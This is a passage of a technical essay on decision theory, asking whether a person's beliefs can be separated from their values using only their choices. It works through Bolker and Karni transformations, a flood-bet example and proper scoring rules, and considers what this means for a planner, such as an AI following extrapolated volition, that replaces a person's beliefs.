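with both sums running over the possibilities in A. The utility function has disappeared, leaving two probability functions and their ratio. Nesov called Q "shouldness".

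One can now mix the two functions:

P′ = αP + (1 − α)Q and Q′ = βP + (1 − β)Q.

Write r for the old ratio Q(A)/P(A). Dividing the top and bottom of the new ratio by P(A) gives

Q′(A)/P′(A) = [β + (1 − β)r] / [α + (1 − α)r].

As long as P′ stays positive, the new ratio rises with r whenever α is greater than β, because its slope has the same sign as α(1 − β) − β(1 − α), which equals α − β. The mixing therefore preserves the ranking of propositions.

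The second version of Eve is such a mixture. In the first version, her utilities are 0, 1 and 2 once the overall expected utility is set to 1, so q is 0, 1/3 and 2/3. The zero causes no problem here. An equal mixture of p and q gives 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2, the probabilities in the second version. Dividing the old q by the new probabilities gives 0, 1 and 4/3, which are the second version's desirabilities in a different unit.

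Nesov concluded that nothing about P distinguishes it as the function that represents knowledge. In his view, a person's prior (the probabilities they start with before seeing the evidence) is as much a part of their preferences as Q is. Choosing a prior is therefore part of specifying what someone values.

Probabilities still affect the ranking. Suppose someone prefers a to b and b to c. If the three are equally likely, they must also prefer "a or c" to "b or c". If a is much less likely than b, they may prefer "b or c" instead. For example, with utilities of 3, 2 and 0 and probabilities of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, "a or c" scores 0.75 and "b or c" scores 1.33. A ranking therefore limits which P and Q can go together, but it doesn't show which of the permitted pairs contains the person's beliefs.

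On the preference-based reading, there is nothing to know beyond a person's ranking of propositions, so Nesov's conclusion follows almost immediately. If we take the belief-based reading instead, the mathematics shows only that the ranking doesn't fully describe the person's mind.

### Two paths and a rotation

The AI researcher Abram Demski, developing an idea of Scott Garrabrant's, turned this into a picture. Plot each proposition as a point, with P(A) on the horizontal axis and Q(A) on the vertical. The slope of the line from the origin to the point is the proposition's expected utility. (Q can now be negative, since Demski didn't make the utilities positive.) Rotating the whole picture by an angle θ gives

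P′ = P cos θ − Q sin θ and Q′ = P sin θ + Q cos θ.

Every line turns by the same angle, so the slopes stay in the same order unless a point crosses the vertical axis, which would make its probability negative.

In Demski's example, a traveller at a fork can go left or right, and there are two ways the world might be. In Left World, the left path leads to a golden city and the right path to badlands full of bandits. In Right World, the right path leads to a fairly nice village and the left path to a swamp. Each combination of world and path has probability 1/4. The table shows what a rotation of 30 degrees does, with the new probabilities rescaled so that they add up to one:

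| | Probability before | Value before | Probability after | Value after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left World, left path | 0.25 | 1 | 0.11 | 3.73 |
| Left World, right path | 0.25 | −1 | 0.39 | −0.27 |
| Right World, left path | 0.25 | −0.5 | 0.32 | 0.06 |
| Right World, right path | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.18 | 1.51 |

Before the rotation, going left is worth 0.25 and going right is worth −0.25. Afterwards they are worth 0.97 and 0.29, so the traveller still goes left. Demski gave the gap between the two paths in Right World after the rotation as 0.9, but it is about 1.45.

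After the rotation, her beliefs look strange, because she expects whichever path she takes to be the wrong one. Each world still has probability 1/2 overall, but the probability that she is in Right World is 0.75 if she goes left, and the probability that she is in Left World is 0.69 if she goes right. Before the rotation, her choice of path was no evidence about which world she was in.

Demski said he had no good intuitive explanation of what the rotated traveller is thinking, but the formula for P′ explains the pattern. The rotation is Bolker's transformation with c ≈ −0.58, which makes good news less likely and bad news more likely. The good combinations are the ones in which the path matches the world, so a match becomes unlikely. The rotated traveller is a pessimist, but she also values the golden city much more than everything else, which compensates for her pessimism.

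The example also depends on treating acts as evidence. Suppose the traveller could stay at the fork, and staying is worth 0.3 in either world. Staying then beats going left, by 0.3 to 0.25 before the rotation and by 1.06 to 0.97 after it. Now suppose she considers only what her choice causes, not what it indicates about the world, and gives each world probability 1/2 whatever she chooses. With the rotated values, going left then scores well above staying, at 1.90, so the two descriptions give different rankings for someone who reasons this way.

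Many philosophers do think people should reason this way. In a case Broome describes, you and your twin each choose whether to act nice or nasty. You each get 5 if both of you act nice and 1 if both act nasty. If only one of you acts nasty, the nasty one gets 7 and the other gets nothing. You think alike, so your acting nice is evidence that your twin will too, and Jeffrey's formula favours acting nice. But you can't influence her choice, and whatever she does, you do better by acting nasty. Broome responds by treating the theory as an account of what would be good rather than of what to do, since you would be glad to learn that you were going to act nice. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* separates Jeffrey's framework from any rule for choosing, and notes that one can use a causal rule within it.

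### Can anything rule the rotation out?

One objection is that probability has a role in learning that utility lacks, since people revise their probabilities when they get new evidence. Nesov replied that Q can be updated on evidence too. Updating either function on B means discarding the possibilities in which B is false and rescaling the rest. The ratio of the updated functions still ranks propositions by their expected utility given B, because the rescaling multiplies every ratio by the same number. The original and rotated descriptions also still give the same preferences after an update. If the traveller discovers that she is in Left World, she prefers the left path by 1 to −1 on one description and by 3.73 to −0.27 on the other.

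People can also compare probabilities with how often things happen. Suppose a coin toss determines which world the traveller is in. After many such journeys, about half of her recorded left turns should have been in Right World, while the rotated probabilities would have led her to expect three quarters. On the belief-based reading, this is a good reason to doubt that someone who knew about the coin ever had the rotated beliefs. A defender of the preference-based reading could reply that the records show which probabilities make good forecasts, but that her preferences still fit both descriptions.

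Finance has a familiar case of probabilities that aren't forecasts. Traders price options with "risk-neutral" probabilities, which give extra weight to states in which money is especially valuable. They obey all the laws of probability, and traders use them every day. (Mathematically they are closer to Karni's transformation than to Bolker's.)

Savage's framework excludes the rotation because it lets people reassign outcomes. Suppose the golden city and the badlands trade places. The left path in Left World is now bad news, so the same rotation raises its probability to 0.39 instead of lowering it to 0.11. Its probability would then depend on what lay at the end of the path. Samet and Schmeidler prove that this can't happen if a person has a ranking for every such assignment and the rankings agree about which events are more likely. Only one probability function then fits all the rankings,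 and the utilities are unique except for their unit and zero point.

Demski thought that using axioms like Savage's to rule out the rotation was cheating. Savage's theory requires a person to rank every assignment of outcomes to states, including impossible ones, and not just those that are easy to imagine, such as swapping a city and some badlands. It also requires his convention about constant acts.

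Another remedy is to stop trying to derive beliefs from preferences. *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Theory* argues that it is "wrong-headed" to reduce the laws of rational belief to the laws of rational desire. Its theorem starts with two rankings, one of how much the person wants things and one of how likely the person thinks those things are. If both rankings satisfy the axioms and fit together properly, the probabilities are unique and the utilities are unique except for their unit and zero point, even if desirability is bounded.

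In the traveller's case, one judgement of likelihood is enough to fix c. If she thinks that taking the left path in Left World is exactly as likely as taking the right path there, c must be zero, because any other value would make one more likely than the other. But that judgement isn't part of her preferences, so she has to report it or someone has to find it out in another way.

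## How the same choices can lead to opposite advice

Any pair of probabilities and utilities that fits a person's preferences can be used to predict her choices, because all such pairs rank her options the same way. But belief substitution replaces the probabilities and keeps only the utilities, which differ from pair to pair. Two planners can therefore know the same things about a person, hold the same opinion about the world and still choose opposite acts for her.

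### Wei Dai's objection

Wei Dai's *Why the beliefs/values dichotomy?* raised the problem in 2009. People tend to think that beliefs can be right or wrong and that values can't, or at least not to the same degree. Dai's most dramatic example was Yudkowsky's proposal for coherent extrapolated volition, in which an AI replaces people's "wrong" beliefs with right ones but treats their values with much more respect. The AI therefore needs to know where beliefs end and values begin, but Nesov's *Bayesian utility* had left that boundary unclear by mixing probability and utility.

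One commenter replied that the choice of representation isn't very interesting, since it doesn't change the person's behaviour. Wei Dai answered that the choice does matter to Yudkowsky's AI, and that if it shouldn't, this looks like an argument against extrapolated volition.

Yudkowsky can partly answer the objection because his AI would work from a model of the person's whole state of mind, which might include beliefs that the person's choices don't reveal. The objection is much harder to answer for a planner that works only from choices. Wei Dai didn't give an example in which two splits lead to different acts, but a simple bet provides one.

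### A bet on a flood

Ana and Bea live beside the same river. Each can take a bet that pays $9 if the river floods this year and loses $1 if it doesn't, and each is indifferent between taking it and leaving it. Within each state (flood or no flood), the stakes are small enough that each extra dollar adds the same utility.

Ana thinks the probability of a flood is 0.1, and a dollar is worth as much to her in a flood as at any other time. The bet's expected utility is 0.1 × 9 − 0.9 × 1 = 0.

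Bea thinks there is a 50% chance of a flood. But a flood would make everything she might buy nine times as expensive, so a dollar would be worth only a ninth as much to her. For her, winning has utility 1, and the bet's expected utility is 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.

They would also agree about every other bet on the flood. Karni's transformation, with g equal to 9 for a flood and 1 otherwise, turns Ana's pair into Bea's. Every bet's expected utility for Bea is therefore 5/9 of its expected utility for Ana. If the prize went up to $10, for example, the bet's expected utility would be 0.1 for Ana and about 0.056 for Bea, and both would take it.

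Now suppose a planner puts the probability of a flood at 0.3 and substitutes this for their own probabilities:

| | Own flood probability | Utility if she wins | Utility if she loses | Bet at her own probability | Bet at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana (pair one) | 0.1 | 9 | −1 | 0 | +2.0 |
| Bea (pair two) | 0.5 | 1 | −1 | 0 | −0.4 |

The planner accepts the bet for Ana and refuses it for Bea. Both decisions make sense. Ana underestimates the risk of a flood, so a bet that pays in a flood is better than she thinks. Bea overestimates it, so the bet is worse than she thinks. But a planner who has seen only a client's choices doesn't know whether the client is like Ana or like Bea.

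Any flood probability strictly between 0 and 1 fits these choices, given a suitable value for money in a flood. If the client is indifferent to the bet, the planner will accept it when the planner's flood probability is higher than hers and refuse it when it is lower. Her choices also fit a probability of 0.3, the planner's own probability, if a dollar is worth about 26 cents to her in a flood. On that description, she already agrees with the planner, so it has nothing to correct.

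Economists often use this kind of description. Many of their models assume a "common prior", meaning that everyone starts with the same probabilities. Karni (2007) notes in *Bayesian Decision Theory and the Representation of Beliefs* that this is harmless as long as the utilities are adjusted to fit the person's preferences and no new information arrives. The same is true of Savage's convention about constant utility, which here amounts to treating every client as Ana. Either assumption will predict which bets the client takes.

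Such an assumption can lead to bad advice once the planner changes the probabilities. If the client is really Bea and the planner treats her as Ana, it will take a bet for her with an expected utility of −0.4, calculated from her utilities and the planner's probability, even if that probability of 0.3 is the best possible estimate. Grant and Karni (2002), in *Why Does it Matter that Beliefs and Valuations be Correctly Represented?*, say that there is no need to separate utility from true probability if the theory is applied only to individual decisions, because only their product matters. That is right for a person who decides for herself, but belief substitution changes only one factor in the product, so the planner has to know each factor separately.

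On the preference-based reading, no further fact makes the client Ana rather than Bea, so there is no definite answer to what she would want if her beliefs were corrected and nothing else changed. On the belief-based reading there is an answer, but we can't infer it from her choices.

### Advice that doesn't depend on the split

Some advice is the same whichever pair the planner uses. To see which, take two acts, A and B, and write d(s) for the difference U(A(s)) − U(B(s)) in state s. With the original utilities, the planner prefers A if Σ Q(s) × d(s) is positive. Karni's transformation divides the utilities in each state by g(s), so with the new utilities the planner prefers A if

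Σ [Q(s) / g(s)] × d(s)

is positive. Suppose that the planner gives every state a positive probability. Since g(s) can be any positive number, the weight Q(s)/g(s) can be any positive number too.

If A is at least as good as B in every state and better in at least one, then no term is negative and at least one is positive, so the planner prefers A whatever g is. Decision theorists then say that A dominates B.

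If A is better in one state and B is better in another, neither dominates. Making g small enough in the state where A is better makes that state's term outweigh all the others, so the planner prefers A. Doing the same in the state where B is better makes the planner prefer B. Both versions fit the person's choices equally well. Apart from acts that are equally good in every state, the planner's advice is therefore fixed only when one act dominates the other. The flood bet is better than no bet in a flood and worse otherwise, so the planner's advice about it isn't fixed.

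Someone who maximises expected utility and thinks every state is possible already prefers a dominating act to the one it dominates. So a planner that acts only on advice that holds for every pair will never overrule her.

The planner can do more if it is certain that some states won't occur. The terms for those states then drop out of the sum, and A only has to be at least as good as B in the remaining states, and better in at least one. The example of Fred's diamond worked because the planner's certainty left a single state, where Karni's transformation can't change which outcome is better.

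The result also assumes that the planner knows nothing about how the value of money varies. Even rough knowledge could be enough to determine whether the bet is worth taking. At a flood probability of 0.3, it is worth taking for any client who values a dollar in a flood at more than about 26% of its value otherwise. If the planner were sure that the client values a dollar at least half as much in a flood as otherwise, the bet would score at least 0.3 × 4.5 − 0.7 × 1 = 0.65. But the planner would need to learn this from something other than the client's bets.

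### The traveller's two sets of values

Jeffrey's theory allows fewer pairs of probabilities and utilities than Karni's transformation, but replacing a person's probabilities while keeping their utilities can still lead to opposite advice. The traveller in Demski's *Probability is real and value is complex* does better on the left path in Left World and on the right path in Right World. She goes left both before and after the rotation.

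Suppose a planner gives Left World a probability of 0.3, whichever path she takes. With her original values, the scores are

left: 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × (−0.5) = −0.05

right: 0.3 × (−1) + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.05.

With the rotated values, they are

left: 0.3 × 3.73 + 0.7 × 0.06 = 1.16

right: 0.3 × (−0.27) + 0.7 × 1.51 = 0.98.

The planner sends her right on one description and left on the other.

The advice differs because the rotation changes how much her choice of path matters in each world. With the original values, the gap between the paths is 2 in Left World and 1 in Right World, so the planner sends her left if it gives Left World a probability above 1/3. With the rotated values, the gaps are 4.00 and 1.45, so the planner sends her left if that probability is above about 0.27. At a probability of 0.3, the planner therefore sends her right with the original values and left with the rotated ones.

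Other pairs allowed by Bolker's theorem give other thresholds. In terms of the number c, which says how far a pair departs from the original, the gap in Left World is

2 × (1 − c²/4) / (1 − c²)

times the gap in Right World. This is 2 when c is zero and grows without limit as c approaches 1 or −1, so the threshold can fall as close to zero as one likes but can never rise above 1/3. A planner who gives Left World a probability above 1/3 will therefore send the traveller left on every permitted pair. Below 1/3, the advice depends on the pair. If one could reweight the two worlds as freely as Karni's transformation allows, the advice would depend on the pair at every probability, because neither path dominates the other.

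In the discussion below his post, Demski pointed out that this kind of theory requires only preferences that relate to a person's current beliefs. Theories that start from gambles with stated probabilities also require preferences about what to do if the probabilities were different. A planner who replaces the traveller's probabilities needs to know what she would prefer if she had other beliefs, and the planner can't work that out from her ranking of propositions alone.

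### Updating instead of replacing

A planner can avoid the problem by using its evidence to update the person's probabilities instead of replacing them. Suppose its flood estimate depends on a gauge upstream. The gauge gives a warning in 54% of the years when the river floods and in 14% of other years, and it has given one this year. The likelihood ratio is therefore 54/14 = 27/7, which means a warning is 27/7 times as likely in a flood year as in another year.

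Under Bayes' rule, a person who learns of the warning multiplies her odds of a flood by the likelihood ratio. Ana's odds were 1 to 9, and they become 3 to 7, which is a probability of 0.3. Bea's odds were even, and they become 27 to 7, which is a probability of about 0.79. The bet now has these expected utilities:

Ana: 0.3 × 9 − 0.7 × 1 = 2.0

Bea: 0.79 × 1 − 0.21 × 1 ≈ 0.59.

Both should accept it. The planner can give this advice without knowing which of them its client resembles.

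Karni proves that this holds for all pairs related by his transformation. Write L(s) for the probability of the evidence in state s. To update, multiply each state's probability by L(s). For a transformed pair, the expected utility of act A becomes proportional to

Σ P′(s) × L(s) × U′(A(s), s) = Σ [P(s) × g(s) / G] × L(s) × [U(A(s)) / g(s)] = (1/G) × Σ P(s) × L(s) × U(A(s)).

The factor g(s) cancels, as it did before the evidence arrived. Bayes' rule also divides by the total probability of the evidence. This probability may differ between the two pairs, but within each pair it is the same for every act, so it doesn't affect the ranking.

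The transformed probabilities contain g(s) and the transformed utilities contain 1/g(s). Belief substitution goes wrong because the planner discards the probabilities, which removes g(s) but leaves 1/g(s) in the utilities. If the planner instead multiplies the probabilities by L(s), both factors stay and cancel.

The rotated traveller can also update safely. Suppose she gets evidence that is 3/7 as likely in Left World as in Right World. On the original description, the probability of Left World falls from 0.5 to 0.3, so she should go right. On the rotated description, the probability falls from 0.25 to 0.12 if she goes left and from 0.69 to 0.49 if she goes right. Going left then scores 0.51 and going right scores 0.65, so she should again go right.

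Karni presented his proof as a criticism of Savage's theory. Ana and Bea have different beliefs, but we can't discover them by watching how they react to news, because they react in the same way. Before the warning, each needed a $9 prize to be indifferent to the bet. After it, each needs only $2.33. The first prize is 27/7 times the second, so their choices reveal how much weight they give the warning, but not the probability they started from.

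Bea's choice depends on whether the planner gives her its evidence or only its conclusion. If it tells her about the gauge, she will take the bet. If it tells her only that the probability of a flood is 0.3, and she believes it, she will refuse. Ana will take the bet in either case.

Updating is safe in the sense that the advice doesn't depend on how one divides the client's preferences into beliefs and values, but the advice can still be bad. Perhaps Bea thought a flood was as likely as not because she had watched a disaster film the night before. Her updated probability of 0.79 would then be much too high, and refusing the bet would serve her better. Updating takes account of new evidence but doesn't correct the prior. Someone who agrees with Nesov that a prior is part of a person's preferences will see nothing to correct. On the belief-based reading, some priors are mistakes, and a planner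 who only updates will leave them in place.

The planner must also know what evidence the client already has. If Ana has heard about the warning and has already raised her probability from 0.1 to 0.3, a planner who counts the warning again will raise it to 0.62.

Replacing a client's probabilities gives the same result as updating them when the planner and the client start from the same prior. A planner who reaches 0.3 after the warning must have started at 0.1, as Ana did, so replacing her 0.1 with 0.3 has the same effect as telling her about the gauge. Wei Dai suggested that something like this might explain why people divide their preferences into beliefs and values as they do. If people share a prior, someone with a lot of information can report a conclusion to a person who trusts him without passing on all the evidence. Evolution might therefore have favoured common priors and moved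 people's differences into their values. He called this answer tentative, and it doesn't help when the client's prior differs from the planner's.

### When conduct changes the probabilities

Neither Ana nor Bea can affect whether the river floods. Updating stops being safe when a person's conduct does affect which state occurs. Insurance is a standard case, because insured people may take less care to avoid a loss, which economists call moral hazard. *On Optimal Insurance in the Presence of Moral Hazard* (Karni, 2008) examines this problem. The flood example can show how an insurer who has a client's preferences right may still offer her a policy with the wrong incentives after new information arrives. Suppose the danger to Ana's house comes from a stream beside it, and she can lower the probability of a flood from 0.3 to 0.1 by clearing her drains. The effort reduces her utility by 1. Her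 insurance policy leaves her with $4 in a flood, after she has paid her share of the damage, and $10 otherwise. Clearing the drains scores 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8.4, and leaving them scores 0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × 10 = 8.2, so she clears them.

The same transformation as before turns Ana's probabilities into Bea's, which are 0.5 if she clears the drains and about 0.79 if she doesn't. But the transformation divides by the total G, which now depends on what she does. G is 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.8 if she clears the drains and 0.3 × 9 + 0.7 × 1 = 3.4 if she doesn't. Dividing the two options' scores by these different totals could change which option scores higher.

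Karni's theory also allows people's conduct to affect how much they value everything that follows. Suppose that Bea's expected utility is multiplied by 1.8 if she clears the drains and by 3.4 if she doesn't, before subtracting the disutility of the effort. Perhaps spending the autumn clearing drains makes her enjoy the whole year less. These factors exactly cancel the two totals, so her scores are also 8.4 and 8.2, and her choices at this stage would not distinguish her from Ana.

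Then they learn of a warning with the same likelihood ratio as before, 27/7, and each updates her probabilities by Bayes' rule:

| | Clears the drains | Leaves the drains |
|---|---|---|
| Ana before the warning | 8.4 | 8.2 |
| Bea before the warning | 8.4 | 8.2 |
| Ana after the warning | 7.2 | 6.3 |
| Bea after the warning | 3.3 | 3.6 |

Ana keeps clearing her drains and Bea stops. Bea now thinks there will probably be a flood whatever she does, and she cares little about money in a flood, so having to pay a share of the damage doesn't give her much reason to keep clearing them. An insurer that treated Bea as if she were Ana would wrongly predict what she will do, even though it had described her earlier preferences perfectly and updated by the right rule.

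The extra factor for each kind of conduct equals the old total G, but the warning changes the total. If Bea clears the drains, the total rises from 1.8 to 3.4, so her score before the cost of effort is 1.8/3.4 = 0.53 times Ana's. If she leaves them, the total rises from 3.4 to 5.98, so that score is 0.57 times Ana's. The factors no longer cancel, and they favour leaving the drains. For any fixed conduct, the factor is the same for every policy, so Ana and Bea would still agree on the best policy if they both had to clear their drains or both had to leave them.

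Karni's worked example is a regatta with three boats. The owner of one boat sets the skipper's pay so that it is just worth the skipper's while to train the crew hard. The owner doesn't realise that the skipper cares about winning for its own sake, and so attributes the wrong probabilities to him. The mistake makes no difference until another boat withdraws. The owner then updates and offers a new contract that pays 143.69 for first place and 137.31 for second. The skipper accepts it but trains the crew lightly, because light training scores 16.59 for him and hard training scores 16.47. The boat's expected profit, by the owner's probabilities, is about 574 instead of the 758 the owner was counting on. A somewhat bigger bonus for winning would have changed the skipper's mind, but the owner had no reason to think he needed one.

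Grant and Karni give an example that doesn't depend on new information. A concert producer hires an advertising agent, who can run a narrow campaign or a more costly wide one that rules out low demand. The agent thinks high, moderate and low demand are equally likely, but he envies the producer, so he values money more when she earns less. From his choices, she infers that he assigns them probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 respectively. She offers to pay him 16, or nothing if demand is low. She expects him to choose the wide campaign, which would earn her 134. He chooses the narrow one, which earns her about 99 on average. She would have made 109 by paying him a small flat fee and accepting a narrow campaign.

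They also describe an agent whose envy adds a fixed amount to his utility when the producer earns less, without changing what an extra dollar is worth to him. The producer infers his probabilities correctly but still offers a contract that fails. Such fixed amounts never affect a choice between bets on the weather, because they are the same whichever bet a person takes, but they matter when someone can make one state more likely than another.

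A planner that advises on health, exercise or home repairs therefore has to be more careful than one that advises on bets. Whether the problem arises depends on the extra factors. If conduct subtracted a fixed amount of utility instead of scaling the value of everything else, Bea's pair wouldn't have matched Ana's choices, because the totals 1.8 and 3.4 would have led to different rankings of some combinations of policy and conduct.

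Karni proves that if the possible news is varied enough, only one set of prior probabilities correctly predicts how a person's preferences about her own conduct will change. An insurer who saw the client stop clearing her drains after the warning could conclude that she wasn't Ana, assuming that she updates by Bayes' rule and that the warning changed only her probabilities. If the warning also changed what she cares about, her new behaviour would again fit more than one description.

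## What evidence beyond choices can separate beliefs from values

On the belief-based reading, a person has one true pair of probabilities and utilities, even if her bets fit many others. The client beside the river could be Ana, who gives a flood a probability of 0.1, or Bea, who gives it 0.5 but would value a dollar in a flood only a ninth as much as a dollar otherwise. To tell which she is, a planner advising her needs evidence other than her bets. The planner could ask what she would choose if the probabilities were different, watch how she behaves when she can make a flood less likely, ask what she believes, or find out what she has had the chance to learn.

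### Choices under stipulated probabilities

In 1983, Karni, David Schmeidler and Karl Vind proposed a method that relies on imagined choices. An observer asks a person how she would rank the available acts if the states had certain probabilities, then compares that ranking with her real one.

In real life, Ana and Bea both need a prize of $9 before they would risk $1 betting on a flood. Suppose the planner tells each of them to imagine that a flood has a 50% chance, and asks how big the prize would need to be then. Ana would need $1. Bea would still need $9, because $9 in a flood is worth only as much to her as $1 in a dry year.

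Let o be the odds a client assigns to a flood (its probability divided by the probability of no flood), and let m be the value to her of a dollar in a flood relative to a dollar otherwise. She needs a prize of 1/(o × m), but at even odds she would need 1/m. Dividing the even-odds prize by the actual one gives o. This is 1/9 for Ana, a probability of 0.1, and 9/9 for Bea, a probability of 0.5.

The calculation assumes that m is the same in both rankings, so imagining different probabilities must not change the client's tastes. An observer can partly check this. *Subjective Probabilities for State Dependent Continuous Utility* (Wakker, 1987) explains that the real and imagined rankings must agree about outcomes within each state that matters to her real choices. If she would prefer $10 to $5 in a flood under the imagined probabilities, she must also prefer $10 under her own. When the outcomes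 are lotteries with known chances, this agreement is enough to determine the relative probabilities of those states.

Wakker shows that agreement about which outcomes are better isn't enough when the outcomes are plain sums of money. Suppose that in the imagined case, going from $1 to $4 in a flood matters three times as much to the client as going from nothing to $1, while in her real choices both steps matter equally. More money is better in both rankings, but no probability can explain the difference between them, because a probability multiplies the value of both steps by the same number. Wakker therefore also requires the rankings to agree about which steps matter more. His theorem applies only when at least three states affect her choices, though two are enough in the flood example because each extra dollar adds the same utility.

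The method partly solves the case of the devastated Mr Smith, who wouldn't care about money if his wife died. He wouldn't pay for a bet that the operation fails, even when told to imagine an even chance of failure. A man who cared about money but thought failure impossible would pay when told to imagine the same chance. So the decision theorist can tell that Mr Smith's indifference comes from grief, but still can't tell how likely he thinks failure is, because no prize has a value that could reveal it.

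In their 1990 paper with the currency example, Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane proved a similar theorem using imaginary acts in which a chance device settles both the state and the prize. *An expected utility theory for state-dependent preferences* (2016) also uses lotteries over states and prizes, and requires preferences among them to match the person's real preferences within each state. Suppose one coin toss brings a flood and $9 on heads, and a dry year and nothing on tails, while another brings a flood and nothing on heads, and a dry year and $1 on tails. Ana prefers the first, by 4.5 to 0.5, and Bea is indifferent. These lotteries can also vary the chance of the flood itself, which shows how bad a flood would be for the client apart from any money, something no bet on the flood can reveal.

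Nobody can offer her a coin toss that causes a flood, so the planner has to rely on what she says she would choose. She has to imagine a different probability of flooding while keeping everything else the same. If she pictures a river that floods every other year, she may also picture high walls and well-stocked shops. A flood there would be easier to live through than the one she faces, so her answers would misrepresent her tastes.

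Real news would be a less fanciful source of evidence. Karni and Schmeidler's *An Expected Utility Theory for State-Dependent Preferences* relies on people's ability to adjust their preferences when they get new information about how likely the states are. But some news would not separate Ana from Bea, who react identically to the warning from the river gauge. Separating them would require telling the client the new probability outright, and she would have to believe it.

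A planner that practises belief substitution can ask the client what she would choose if she shared its probabilities, such as a 0.3 probability of a flood. Ana and Bea would each name the act that belief substitution selects for her. The planner then doesn't have to work out what the client actually believes, but it does have to trust her answer to a hypothetical question. An AI system that learns only from recorded behaviour doesn't have such an answer.

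### Conduct that changes the odds

What people do to prevent a flood or a heart attack also reveals something about their beliefs. The economist Jacques Drèze began to develop this idea in 1961. Theories like Savage's often assume that people don't care whether a lottery takes place before or after they learn the state, such as whether there is a flood. According to Karni, Drèze allowed people to prefer that the lottery take place first, and took this preference as a sign that they think they can influence the state.

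For example, Ana lives beside a stream and can clear her drains, which lowers her utility by 1 and the probability of a flood from 0.3 to 0.1. Suppose her insurance covers all the damage and she has a ticket that pays $20, which would add 20 to her utility. A coin toss decides whether the ticket pays in a flood or in a dry year. If the toss comes before she decides about the drains, she clears them when the ticket pays in a dry year, for an expected utility of 0.9 × 20 − 1 = 17. She leaves them when it pays in a flood, for an expected utility of 0.3 × 20 = 6. The average is 11.5. If the toss comes after the flood season, the ticket adds 10 to her expected utility whatever she does, so she leaves the drains and gets 10. If she couldn't affect the stream, she would get 10 whenever the toss came.

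Drèze didn't say how people exert this influence, but Karni's model includes their conduct. He replaces states with "effects", which settle bets as states do but may depend on what the person does. Before she acts, she may receive a signal. In one of his examples, the signal is the result of a cholesterol test, the conduct is a diet and exercise regimen, the effect is her later state of health, and the bets are insurance policies. She ranks plans that specify her conduct and her bet for every possible signal and for the case of no signal.

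Karni uses these plans to identify bets of constant utility, whose payments exactly offset any harm or benefit from the effect itself. A person who holds such a bet is equally well off whether or not there is a flood, so news about the probability of a flood won't change how strongly she prefers leaving the drains to clearing them. Karni infers the converse, that if a person holds a bet and no news ever changes the strength of her preferences about her own conduct, the bet must have constant utility. An observer can measure the strength of these preferences by what she would give up in the parts of her plan that cover other signals.

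Consider a client who has Ana's beliefs about the stream but values a dollar in a flood at half its usual value. A warning with the same likelihood ratio as before, 27/7, raises the probability of a flood from 0.1 to 0.3 if she clears the drains and from 0.3 to 0.62 if she doesn't. The table shows how much she gains by clearing them:

| Her bet | Gain before the warning | Gain after the warning |
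|---|---|---|
| $10 whatever happens | 0.2 × 5 − 1 = 0 | 0.32 × 5 − 1 ≈ 0.6 |
| $20 in a flood, $10 otherwise | −1 | −1 |

With $20 in a flood and $10 otherwise, the gain equals the cost of the effort, both before and after. An observer can conclude that $20 in a flood is worth as much to the client as $10 in a dry year, and can then calculate her probabilities from her ordinary bets. This also shows that Savage's convention is false for her, since $10 has a different utility in a flood than in a dry year. Karni points out that the convention is a testable hypothesis in his theory.

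The method works only if such bets exist, and none do if no sum of money would leave Mr Smith as well off without his wife as with her. The person's conduct must also be able to change the probabilities, so the method can't distinguish Ana from Bea beside the river, where they can do nothing about a flood. Finally, effort must reduce the person's utility by the same amount whichever constant-utility bet they hold. Bea violated this condition in the insurance example, where clearing the drains made her enjoy everything else less.

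Karni also assumes that news changes people's beliefs but not their tastes. He gives the example of a genetic test for a mutation that greatly increases the risk of breast and ovarian cancer. A woman who has the mutation can reduce the risk by having her ovaries removed. But a positive result might also change how much she wants children, or how she values the years ahead. Her preferences about surgery would then change for a reason unrelated to probability, and Karni's method would separate her beliefs from her tastes incorrectly.

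### Paying for an honest answer

Mrs Smith could ask her husband what he thinks, but he might give her a comforting or careless answer. Statisticians try to prevent this with proper scoring rules, which pay people according to their stated probability and what then happens. A rule is proper if people maximise their expected payment by stating the probability they believe.

In one common rule, a person who states a probability r for a flood receives 1 − (1 − r)² dollars if there is a flood and 1 − r² dollars if there isn't. If she believes the probability is p, her expected payment is

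p × [1 − (1 − r)²] + (1 − p) × [1 − r²].

The slope of this expression in r is 2(p − r), so the expression is highest when r equals p. Ana, who believes the probability is 0.1, expects 91 cents if she says 0.1 and 75 cents if she says 0.5.

Bea wants to maximise utility rather than dollars. If a dollar in a flood is worth m times its usual value, the best report is

r = (p × m) / (p × m + 1 − p).

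With p = 0.5 and m = 1/9, this is 0.1. Bea gets an expected utility of about 0.51 by saying 0.1, against 0.42 by telling the truth. She gives the same answer as Ana because a scoring rule is a menu of bets, and she and Ana rank all bets on the flood the same way. Paying them in lottery tickets would remove any distortion from their attitude to risk, but the prize would still be worth less to Bea in a flood.

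Joseph Kadane and Robert Winkler showed in 1988 that a person's other stakes in an event can have a similar effect. Suppose a homeowner will have $50,000 if there is a flood and $100,000 if there isn't, and an extra dollar is worth twice as much to her when she has half as much money. If she thinks the probability of a flood is 0.2, the formula with m = 2 gives a report of 0.4/1.2, or one third. Her taste for money depends only on how much she has, not on whether there is a flood, but exaggerating the danger gives her a little extra insurance.

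Betting odds have the same defect, as the example with dollars and yen shows. "When Fair Betting Odds Are Not Degrees of Belief" (Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, 1990) discusses it. "The interference problem for the betting interpretation of degrees of belief" describes another problem, which is that a person's belief in a proposition may differ from her belief that it would be true if she bet on it. Suppose Ana believes her stream has a 0.1 probability of flooding. If she bet a large amount that it would flood, she would stop clearing her drains, so her betting odds would reflect a probability of 0.3.

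One remedy is to ask the person about cases in which he has nothing at stake. Mr Smith is a surgeon, so the decision theorist could pay him to predict the results of the same operation on strangers. His grief would then not affect his answers, but his wife may be weaker or stronger than the usual patient, and only he knows how he has allowed for that. Another remedy is to ask him without paying. If he says the chance of success is one half and his bets imply two thirds, then on the belief-based reading his wife has good reason to go by what he says, though she has to assume that he is honest and knows what he believes.

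### The most reasonable interpretation

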